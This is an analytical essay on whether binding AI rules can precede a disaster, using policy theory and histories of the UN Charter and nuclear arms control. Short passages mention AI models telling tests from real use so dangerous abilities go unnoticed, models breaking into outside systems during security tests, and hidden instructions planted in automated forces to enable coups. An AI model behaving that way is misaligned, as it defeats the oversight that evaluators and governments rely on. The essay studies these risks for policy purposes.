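# Can binding AI rules be adopted before a catastrophe?

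## The claim that binding rules need a disaster

A binding rule on artificial intelligence (AI) is an obligation in a statute or treaty whose breach has a legal consequence. Few such rules apply to the most capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counted twelve companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management practices were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

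Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to go much further in regulating AI only after a disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of one AI company told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because governments would then regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Mario Herger, a technology researcher in Silicon Valley, speaks of an "AI Pearl Harbor". *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) quotes his 2021 prediction that safety will take priority only once an attack has killed thousands of people or stolen hundreds of billions of euros from a government.

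These are hunches, but Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue for the same expectation in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They write that durable regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and more often follow a systemic failure. They do not wish for a crisis, and most of their advice is about what to prepare before one.

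Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the present deadlock to four problems. First, the United States and China treat AI as a contest for supremacy. As of March 2026, the US government saw no reason to accept treaty limits that it could impose at home if it chose, and China could not accept inspections that would open model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes to outsiders. Second, international institutions lack enforcement power, and the search for consensus at the United Nations pushes negotiations towards the weakest terms that every country will accept. Third, private companies hold most of the technical knowledge and have far more money than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues compare an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union allotted to implementing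 and enforcing its AI Act. Fourth, the parties dispute the facts. A treaty needs some shared estimate of the danger it addresses, but companies run most of the tests of what their own models can do.

Great-power rivalry and weak international institutions mainly obstruct treaties. A parliament can bind companies on its own territory without other countries' consent, although the fear of losing ground to China comes up in national debates too. The claim that binding rules need a disaster is therefore more convincing for global agreements than for national laws.

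In this account, a crisis can ease the deadlock because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes inaction look worse. Whether rules follow then depends on four factors. Officials and the public must see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Someone must hold authority that others accept as legitimate. An institutional pathway, such as a legal mandate or an international forum, must already exist in most cases, because crises speed up the use of these mechanisms but rarely create them. Finally, the main actors' incentives must align well enough to sustain a reform after attention moves on.

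Wilkinson and colleagues draw the factors from three cases. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the contagion spread, and central banks already had the means to act. The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III capital standards followed. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain, whose health service lost £92 million, reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but there was little international response because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count and perhaps several times that number, but the resulting Pandemic Agreement leaves critical matters unaddressed or non-binding.

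All three cases begin with a crisis, so comparing them helps explain why some crises lead to more law than others, but it cannot show that law needs a crisis. Testing that claim requires looking at rules that governments accepted without a prior disaster and at proposals that failed in years without one.

### Checks on whoever controls AI

The claim matters most for rules that restrain the people who control highly capable, obedient AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* describes how surveillance, prediction and automated decisions could give a small number of organisations disproportionate authority, even when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* adds that automated armed forces could make coups easier, whether outsiders take over the systems, insiders plant hidden instructions in them, or leaders already in office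 use them for a "self-coup". 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the end point as the political disempowerment of almost all humans.

Delay can make a binding rule harder to impose because the actors it would bind may be gaining power in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one way this could happen. Suppose two groups follow the same growth curve and one is a year ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. If growth is super-exponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the one-year lead equals one doubling at first, later two and then four. The leader's output goes from twice the follower's to four times and then sixteen times. A legislature that could have imposed a limit at the start may face a much stronger opponent a few years later. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought,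 says in an interview presented by Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to institutions with vast AI workforces.

After an oil spill, an angry legislature can still pass new rules, but a successful seizure of power would remove the people able to pass them. This argument for acting early has a weak point, however. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions, concentration of power alone does not establish a catastrophe; one also has to explain why the available means of correction fail. If courts, elections and rival companies keep working, a limited abuse could serve as a warning shot, making the worst case credible while lawmakers can still respond. If those means fail early, lawmakers may have no later chance to adopt binding rules.

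### Necessary, sufficient or merely faster

The claim that rules need a disaster can be about necessity or about frequency. In its strict form, it holds that governments never bind powerful actors without a disaster. One anticipatory agreement, meaning a binding rule adopted before the harm it guards against has occurred, would refute this if it stopped somebody from doing something they wanted to do and could have done. A ban on something nobody had planned would be weak evidence against it. Because some disaster precedes almost every law, an earlier event should count only if it involved the same kind of harm and visibly influenced the people who adopted the rule. The Chatham House wording, which includes "rarely", is a claim about frequency, so one exception does not refute it. It can be tested only by counting successes and failures, both with and without disasters.

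Others assume that a disaster is enough to produce binding rules if the harm is large and visible. A great disaster with no binding rule after it would refute that, and COVID-19 comes close. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) observe in *During Disaster* that school shootings seize public attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival camps fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. A defender could narrow the claim to disasters where Chatham House's four factors are present. A disaster with all four and no binding rule would refute this too, but someone would have to judge the factors before looking at the outcome, because otherwise a defender could explain any failure by saying that a factor was missing.

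The mildest version of the claim is that a disaster only speeds up the adoption of a rule that already has drafts, supporters and an institution to run it. Two findings would count against this version: a rule that arose after a disaster with no earlier draft or institution behind it, or comparable rules that took just as long with a disaster as without one. Drafts that sat for a decade and passed right after an accident are harder to interpret. They fit "faster" and "necessary" equally well, because nobody can observe whether or when they would have passed without the accident. The distinction matters in practice because work done before a disaster can itself lead to law if disasters only speed up adoption, but is only preparation if they are necessary.

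### How an event becomes a law

Political scientists have studied this kind of delay for decades. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three largely independent streams in policymaking. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programmes or a sudden event lead officials to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood change what legislators are willing to risk.

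A policy window opens when the streams coincide, and it is usually short. Someone has to attach a ready proposal to the problem of the day before attention moves on. Kingdon calls these people policy entrepreneurs. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that adds another hurdle. After a proposal reaches the agenda, it must still get through a separate round of bargaining to become law, and at that stage vetoes and party numbers matter more than the original alarm.

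In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

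The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989 shows the parts working together. Oil spill legislation had been stalled in Congress for fourteen years, so the policy stream already contained proposals. The spill drew attention to the problem, public outrage changed the politics, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Birkland contrasts this with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had intangible effects, an already highly polarised political setting and less concrete results.

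Later research suggests that single dramatic events matter less than is popularly claimed. DeLeo and colleagues report that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that accumulated experience with a problem opens them more often. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone learned from the event, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. COVID-19 fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts. AI harms that build up slowly across many countries would also fit it badly.

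### What can set a rule in motion

Birkland's definition includes events that reveal a possible harm without causing it, and the word "disaster" doesn't distinguish between the kinds of events that might prompt a rule. The clearest kind is mass harm, in which many people die or lose a great deal and everyone can see it. A near miss shows the danger but does little or no lasting damage. Cuthbertson describes one from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass on the alarm. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests, may be an AI example.

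Unlike a near miss, the discovery of a hidden danger reveals a hazard that already existed and was perhaps still growing. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A scientific forecast uses theory, measurement or experiment to predict a harm before anyone has observed it. Forecasts have already led several companies to release new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies adopted those safeguards voluntarily, however, and it is still unclear how often a forecast leads a legislature to act.

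A treaty that followed a near miss refutes the claim that binding rules require mass harm, but not the broader claim that they require some alarming event. Only rules based on a forecast or simple foresight are evidence against the broader claim.

"Success" needs the same care, because a signed text may change nothing. A rule can reach four levels:

- Adopted: a legislature has passed the text, or states have agreed on it.
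- In force: the obligation legally binds the actors it is meant to restrain. A treaty that the most important states never join fails here, even if many others ratify it.
- Enforced: somebody can detect a breach, and breaches bring consequences in practice.
- Durable: the rule still binds after governments have changed, or after a powerful party has come to find it costly.

Enforcement is the hardest level to judge from outside. If no violations are recorded, everyone may have complied, or nobody may have looked for them. Durability matters most for checks on growing power, because the restrained party will be better able to escape them later.

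### What AI has and has not done by December 2026

AI has already hurt people. Cuthbertson cites 253 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2024. Some cases in the database were fatal, including ones involving self-driving cars. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, though there is little data on how common it is. They also report growing evidence of its use in real cyberattacks. The newest survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), dates from November and excludes military uses. Its contributors conclude that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have caused considerable tangible harm, while effects on employment and education are accumulating more gradually.

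No AI accident or attack has killed people on the scale that Herger had in mind, no AI system has permanently escaped human control, and no group has used obedient AI to take over a state. The evidence for these dangers comes mainly from tests of models and expert judgement, and the World Internet Conference says the conditions that could trigger them are not understood well enough. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

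Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence without casualties, but only if someone records and shares them. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for this.

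## The United Nations and the order built after 1945

The founding of the United Nations is the example people most often give of a disaster leading to binding rules. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and in June 1945 fifty countries signed a treaty that prohibited the use of force between states and gave a council the power to stop it. The order of events fits the claim, but it is harder to show that the war caused the treaty, because a similar attempt after the First World War had failed and officials wrote most of the new treaty while the fighting was still going on.

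### What earlier attempts left unbound

Governments had tried to regulate war before either world war. Delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague in 1899, and from 44 countries in 1907, to agree rules on the means of warfare and to establish a Permanent Court of Arbitration. They did not prohibit states from starting wars. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) reports that no country held a veto, but a signatory to the principal convention could renounce its obligations with one year's notice. The conferences show that states could agree rules on war without a general war to prompt them, but because states could renounce their obligations so easily, this is weak evidence against the claim that binding rules are adopted only after a catastrophe.

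The victors of the First World War went further in the Covenant of the League of Nations, Part I of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. The text, in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, delayed war without banning it. Members had to take a serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, then wait three months after the ruling before fighting. If the Council members outside the dispute could not agree on a report, League members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary. Article 10 obliged members to defend one another's territory against aggression, but the Council could only "advise" on how. A member that went to war in breach of the dispute procedures faced an immediate trade embargo, but the Council could only recommend military force. Most decisions needed unanimity, and any member could leave on two years' notice.

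The US Senate rejected even the limited obligations in the League of Nations Covenant. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge argued that Article 10 would take away Congress's power to declare war. James recounts that 35 of the 49 Republican senators would have accepted the Covenant with a statement that Congress could require the country to withdraw. President Woodrow Wilson refused the change, and the treaty fell well short of the necessary two-thirds majority. The League then failed to restrain its leading members. After invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and left the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League recommended sanctions but no military action. Even a disaster as large as the First World War was therefore not enough to produce a rule that states obeyed.

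### A charter written during the war

American officials began planning a replacement for the League of Nations within four months of the outbreak of war in Europe. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* dates the first US advisory committee to 27 December 1939, almost two years before the United States joined the fighting. In August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt and British prime minister Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of common principles that referred to a future "wider and permanent system of general security". Twenty-six states at war with Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed those principles on 1 January 1942, in a declaration that first used the name "United Nations". The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China committed themselves to establishing a general international organisation in October 1943.

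Most of the drafting happened out of public view. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a tentative study by van der Merwe and Hadshar based on 20 hours of work, traces the drafting through the US State Department, where Leo Pasvolsky led the planning. A subcommittee met 45 times in nine months and gave Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. By the end of that year the draft had all the basic parts of the later Charter: a small council with a veto for the four main Allies, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

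Two conferences in 1944 turned such plans into agreed proposals. In July, delegates at Bretton Woods settled the postwar financial order and the institutions that became the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Soviet Union, Haiti, Liberia and New Zealand declared that they would not be subject to the conference's decisions, according to World History Encyclopedia's *How the United Nations was Born from WWII*. The four main Allies then met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, and agreed on the structure of the new organisation but not on how its Security Council would vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, settled the voting rules at Yalta in February 1945.

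The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, while Germany and Japan were still fighting. James writes that its planners feared countries would lose interest in world affairs once peace came and turn to rebuilding their own cities. They had some reason to worry, since several senior diplomats went home early after Germany surrendered in May. In Kingdon's terms, the planners expected peace to close the policy window. Building public support also took government effort. The State Department sent the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people, and van der Merwe and Hadshar report that the share of Americans who had heard of the proposals rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent in March 1945.

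Nuclear weapons had no influence on the Charter's text. Delegates signed it on 26 June, twenty days before the first nuclear test and six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. The US Senate approved it on 28 July by 89 votes to 2, and it came into force in October. John Foster Dulles, who advised the American delegation and later became secretary of state, said in 1953 that none of them had known of the bomb. He called the Charter "obsolete before it actually came into force" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft, 2020). Governments addressed the control of atomic energy separately, starting with the Baruch Plan of 1946.

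### What the Charter binds

Unlike the Covenant, the Charter contains a general ban on force. Article 2(4) bars all members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack until the Security Council has acted. The Council decides whether a threat to peace exists, and it can then order economic sanctions or authorise military action. Members agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions.

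Article 27 limits these powers. Any non-procedural decision needs the agreement of all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it may veto sanctions or the use of force. The ban on force formally binds the five, but the Council cannot enforce it against any of them without that member's consent. Russia used its veto in this way in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. The same five seats carried a veto when the Council met on AI in September 2026.

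James finds that the political leaders of all four main Allies wanted a veto, although a common account blames Stalin for it. According to James, they disagreed only about whether a state should have to abstain in disputes to which it was a party. The American plan of December 1943 required this, but Stalin rejected the requirement. By January 1945 Roosevelt also had doubts about it, and worried that the Council could take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico without an American vote.

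Smaller states opposed the veto at San Francisco, and in principle they had enough votes to defeat it. The United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* records that every part of the Charter needed a two-thirds majority. The Australian delegate, Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto over military action, where the great powers would carry the burden, but objected to one over peaceful settlement. Senator Thomas Connally, an American delegate, responded by tearing up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates. He told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. The veto passed by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

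The five permanent members also made their privilege very hard to remove, since any amendment to the Charter needs the consent of each of them. By the levels set out earlier, the Charter has been in force and durable for eight decades, but whether it is enforced depends on who breaks it. Its military provisions never worked as planned. Article 43 required members to negotiate agreements to provide the Council with armed forces, but Cold War tensions left the committee meant to direct them effectively defunct by 1948.

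### Why a winner might accept limits

The veto made the Charter tolerable to the strongest states, but it does not explain why the United States wanted institutions when it could have acted alone. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, treats this as a general puzzle about the aftermath of great wars. Victory suddenly gives the leading state much more power. It can then dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that restrain every state, including itself.

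A winner that shows restraint gives up immediate gains that it could have taken by force. In return, it gets the cooperation of weaker states, which might otherwise resist, or hold off on commitments in the hope of a better deal once the winner has declined. These states accept an order that favours the winner because it also protects them from domination and abandonment. If the institutions become established, the arrangement can survive later shifts in power. Ikenberry calls this "strategic restraint" and compares the result to a constitution, under which losing one contest does not mean losing everything.

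Ikenberry expects the bargain to be easier when the gap in power is large and when the states involved are democracies, whose commitments others find more credible. In 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had a lead but was dealing with undemocratic governments. In 1945 the United States had a much bigger lead and democratic partners in western Europe. He blames the failure in 1919 more on Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power than on the circumstances, and thinks a bargain was within reach.

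This theory fits the economic institutions and NATO, the Western military alliance, better than it fits the Security Council. Ikenberry's main evidence is that relations among the industrial democracies stayed stable after the Soviet threat disappeared, although balance-of-power theories predicted that they would loosen. On the Council, however, the United States accepted few limits that it could not veto, and the undemocratic Soviet Union joined on the same terms. The political scientist Robert Gilpin's rival theory seems sufficient to explain the Council. It holds that a great war establishes who is strongest, and the winners write rules that reflect the new ranking. In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), the historian Roberts also faulted Ikenberry's book for containing too little history. Ikenberry returned to the argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War, the rise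 of China and the first Trump administration had challenged it.

### Suffering, power or preparation

The suffering of the war, the shift in power and the drafts written in advance are all possible explanations for the Charter, but they were also present in 1919, so something else must explain why the two outcomes differed. By 1919, millions had died, the United States had become much stronger, and Wilson had commissioned about 150 scholars to prepare for the peace.

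The war's suffering helps to explain why governments were willing to act, but not so much when they started, since American planning began before most of the deaths. John F. Kennedy, who covered the San Francisco conference as a young journalist, doubted that even this war had been terrible enough to make states give up sovereignty. James quotes his view that they would not do so until people were "so horrified by war that they will go to any extent" to avoid another.

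The distribution of power explains who received a veto much better than suffering or preparation does. Britain wanted France to have a seat as a second European power, though France had contributed little to the drafting and had to be persuaded to accept. The United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. Preparation does explain how fifty delegations could finish in two months, but that preparation was itself tied to the disaster. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that the American work had effectively paused and got properly under way only in early 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

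The clearest difference from 1919 was in American politics. Roosevelt put prominent Republicans in the delegation, and the veto met the objection about sovereignty that had helped keep the United States out of the League. President Harry Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. Lodge's grandson, by then a senator, said his grandfather would have approved of the new treaty. The exemption for the strongest states was, in effect, a condition of their joining.

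There are only two world wars to compare, and they differed in many ways, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The case therefore fits both the view that disasters are necessary and the milder view that they speed up work already begun.

### Rules written by the strongest

This history gives firmer evidence about who writes the rules after a disaster. In May 1919 the defeated Germans sent the Allies their own scheme for a League, in 66 articles. The Allies called their own version "much more practical" and declined to discuss the matter until the League existed, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. In 1945 the original invitations to the San Francisco conference went only to states that had declared war on Germany and Japan. Article 53 of the UN Charter allowed regional measures against former "enemy states" without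 the Security Council's approval. The new trusteeship system covered territories taken from the defeated powers and those already under League mandates, but it covered other British and French colonies only if their governments volunteered them.

Weaker parties did win some concessions. Time magazine judged that the great powers "yielded on point after point to small nations" although they did not have to. When the Soviet foreign minister demanded a veto even over discussion, the Americans appealed to Stalin, who gave way. Civil society groups secured a reference to education, a commission on human rights and a formal link between the UN and private organisations. The great powers ignored them on security, the veto and the colonies.

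Wilkinson and colleagues warn that anyone unprepared for an AI crisis "will have policy change imposed on them", and advise governments to draft treaties in advance. The Charter's history only partly supports this advice. Germany in 1919 and Australia in 1945 both arrived with detailed proposals but lacked the power to insist on them.

This is a serious drawback of waiting if the rules are meant to restrain the most powerful AI developers and governments. Lawmakers drafting rules after a crisis would depend on the companies' technical knowledge. A government or frontier developer that came out of the crisis stronger could demand an exemption as a condition of taking part, as the great powers did in 1945. Ikenberry's theory gives some reason for hope, because a leader that needs willing partners and expects its advantage to shrink may accept real limits. A leader whose advantage was growing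 with every doubling of output would gain much less from accepting them.

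## Nuclear controls from the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. The offer failed, and governments built the present system of nuclear controls piece by piece over the next fifty years. People who want similar controls on AI often cite that system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich argues that the familiar account, in which the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is too simple. The events that preceded each agreement support this criticism.

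### An offer to give up the bomb

Two atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. By November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control of atomic energy, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to work out how to establish it.

The most detailed plan came from five consultants to the US State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs require many of the same production steps, so a country could lawfully go most of the way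 to a weapon, and inspectors would have to judge its good faith. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. They also doubted that outsiders could keep up with the technology, since people who had never heard of a factory's operating principle would not know what to look for.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and it alone would run the plants that could make bomb material. This seemed feasible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Countries could still operate power stations and research reactors under licence. Ownership would also make inspection simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, the discovery of a national enrichment plant would prove a breach,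 whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. The report accepted that the United States would eventually lose nearly all of its special advantages.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised version in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), as his speech is now known, kept the Authority but added penalties, fixed in advance, for possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape these penalties. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for long debate.

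The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, while the Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only when the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could pull out partway without giving up much. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained at the time that his government wanted to see Moscow's cards before deciding whether to continue.

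Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish breaches under its own law, and the veto would stay. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

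Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but cautions that this does not mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American policymakers relied on the bomb to make up for a shrinking army, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have shown an enemy where to strike. The veto probably mattered less than the dispute over it made it seem, because war was the only real sanction against a great power.

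This case counts heavily against the idea that a large, visible harm is enough to produce a binding rule. Several of the four factors that Wilkinson and colleagues list were at least partly present. Officials and the public recognised the danger, the UN provided a forum, and a detailed plan was ready within eight months of Hiroshima. However, the two strongest states lacked a shared incentive to accept the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the bomb and the war before it made unusually radical proposals respectable, and that no other weapon attracted such proposals in the 1940s. But Hiroshima also showed governments how valuable the weapon was, and the Soviet programme sped up afterwards.

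### An agency with almost nothing to inspect

The next attempt came in December 1953, without an accident or attack to prompt it. The Soviet Union had by then tested atomic bombs and a thermonuclear device. President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that other countries would eventually learn to make the bomb, and that even a vastly larger arsenal could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. In that speech, *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new agency, which would store it and allocate it to medicine, farming and electricity. One attraction was that countries could start without the "mutual suspicions" that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause.

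David Fischer, a diplomat who helped negotiate the agency's statute and later worked there, describes disarmament as its chief purpose. In *Looking back*, he writes that the agency would draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither country had enough for a knock-out blow. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower also wanted to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks, turn public attention away from its military uses and shape the emerging world order.

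The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in July 1955 and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes a dilemma American officials faced as they prepared for the final conference. Helping other countries build reactors would also bring them closer to building bombs, and nobody knew whether effective inspection was technically possible. The officials considered abandoning the policy but decided that less careful suppliers would take their place. Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA's *Statute* in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

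The statute bound governments only lightly. The agency could inspect projects it had assisted and other nuclear activities governments asked it to cover. If it found a breach, it could report to the Security Council, where the permanent members still had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. Fischer writes that by 1957 none of the tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to happen soon. There was a glut of nuclear material, and suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers.

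Inspection started slowly too. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the atomic energy body of six western European countries, inspect its own members, which kept IAEA inspectors out of most of western Europe until 1978. The Soviet Union most wanted oversight of West Germany, so the agreement removed its main reason to support IAEA inspections. India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division, and lost by 17 votes to 6. Under rules adopted in 1961, inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, and a government could refuse any individual inspector. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

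### The missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Very few people died and nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the crisis was a near miss.

During the crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. American negotiators had proposed a rapid communications link in disarmament talks before the crisis.

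The larger result was the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The main obstacle was underground testing, because distant instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. The treaty left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from afar.

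Fischer dates the superpowers' search for common ground in arms control to the aftermath of the crisis, but the crisis was not the only cause. Public anxiety about radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. The treaty therefore followed years of accumulating harm as well as a sudden scare, which fits what DeLeo and colleagues found about accumulated experience.

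Unlike the IAEA's early rules, the test ban restrained the strongest states. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and none did so again. However, the two superpowers moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

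### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) began as an Irish proposal in 1958. France tested its first bomb in 1960. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. As more countries mastered the technology, concern grew that they would acquire weapons too. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It was closer to a response to a forecast than the test ban was, because the new nuclear powers had not attacked anyone.

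Under the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith". The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which covers the five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty sets these states no deadline for disarming and does not oblige them to accept inspections.

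*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that explains why the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after failing to reach agreement in 1946. By the 1960s each could destroy the other, and both had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to renounce the bomb before building one, while the NPT let both superpowers keep their weapons.

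The treaty's members made it permanent in 1995, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty's contribution to this is uncertain, since alliances, costs and outside pressure also discouraged governments from building bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Members can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

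### How safeguards work

The NPT required more comprehensive inspections than the early IAEA rules, which covered individual plants and shipments. In 1971 the agency adopted a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, under which a country declares all its nuclear material and where it is. The country keeps accounts of the material in each plant or part of a plant, and inspectors check the records, count items and take their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

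Inspectors compare what should be in a plant with what they find there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should have 90 left, so if inspectors find 88, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country might need for a first bomb. Small discrepancies are normal because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. In a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1 per cent is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

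The aim is to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter it by the risk of detection. The agency cannot physically stop anyone from taking material.

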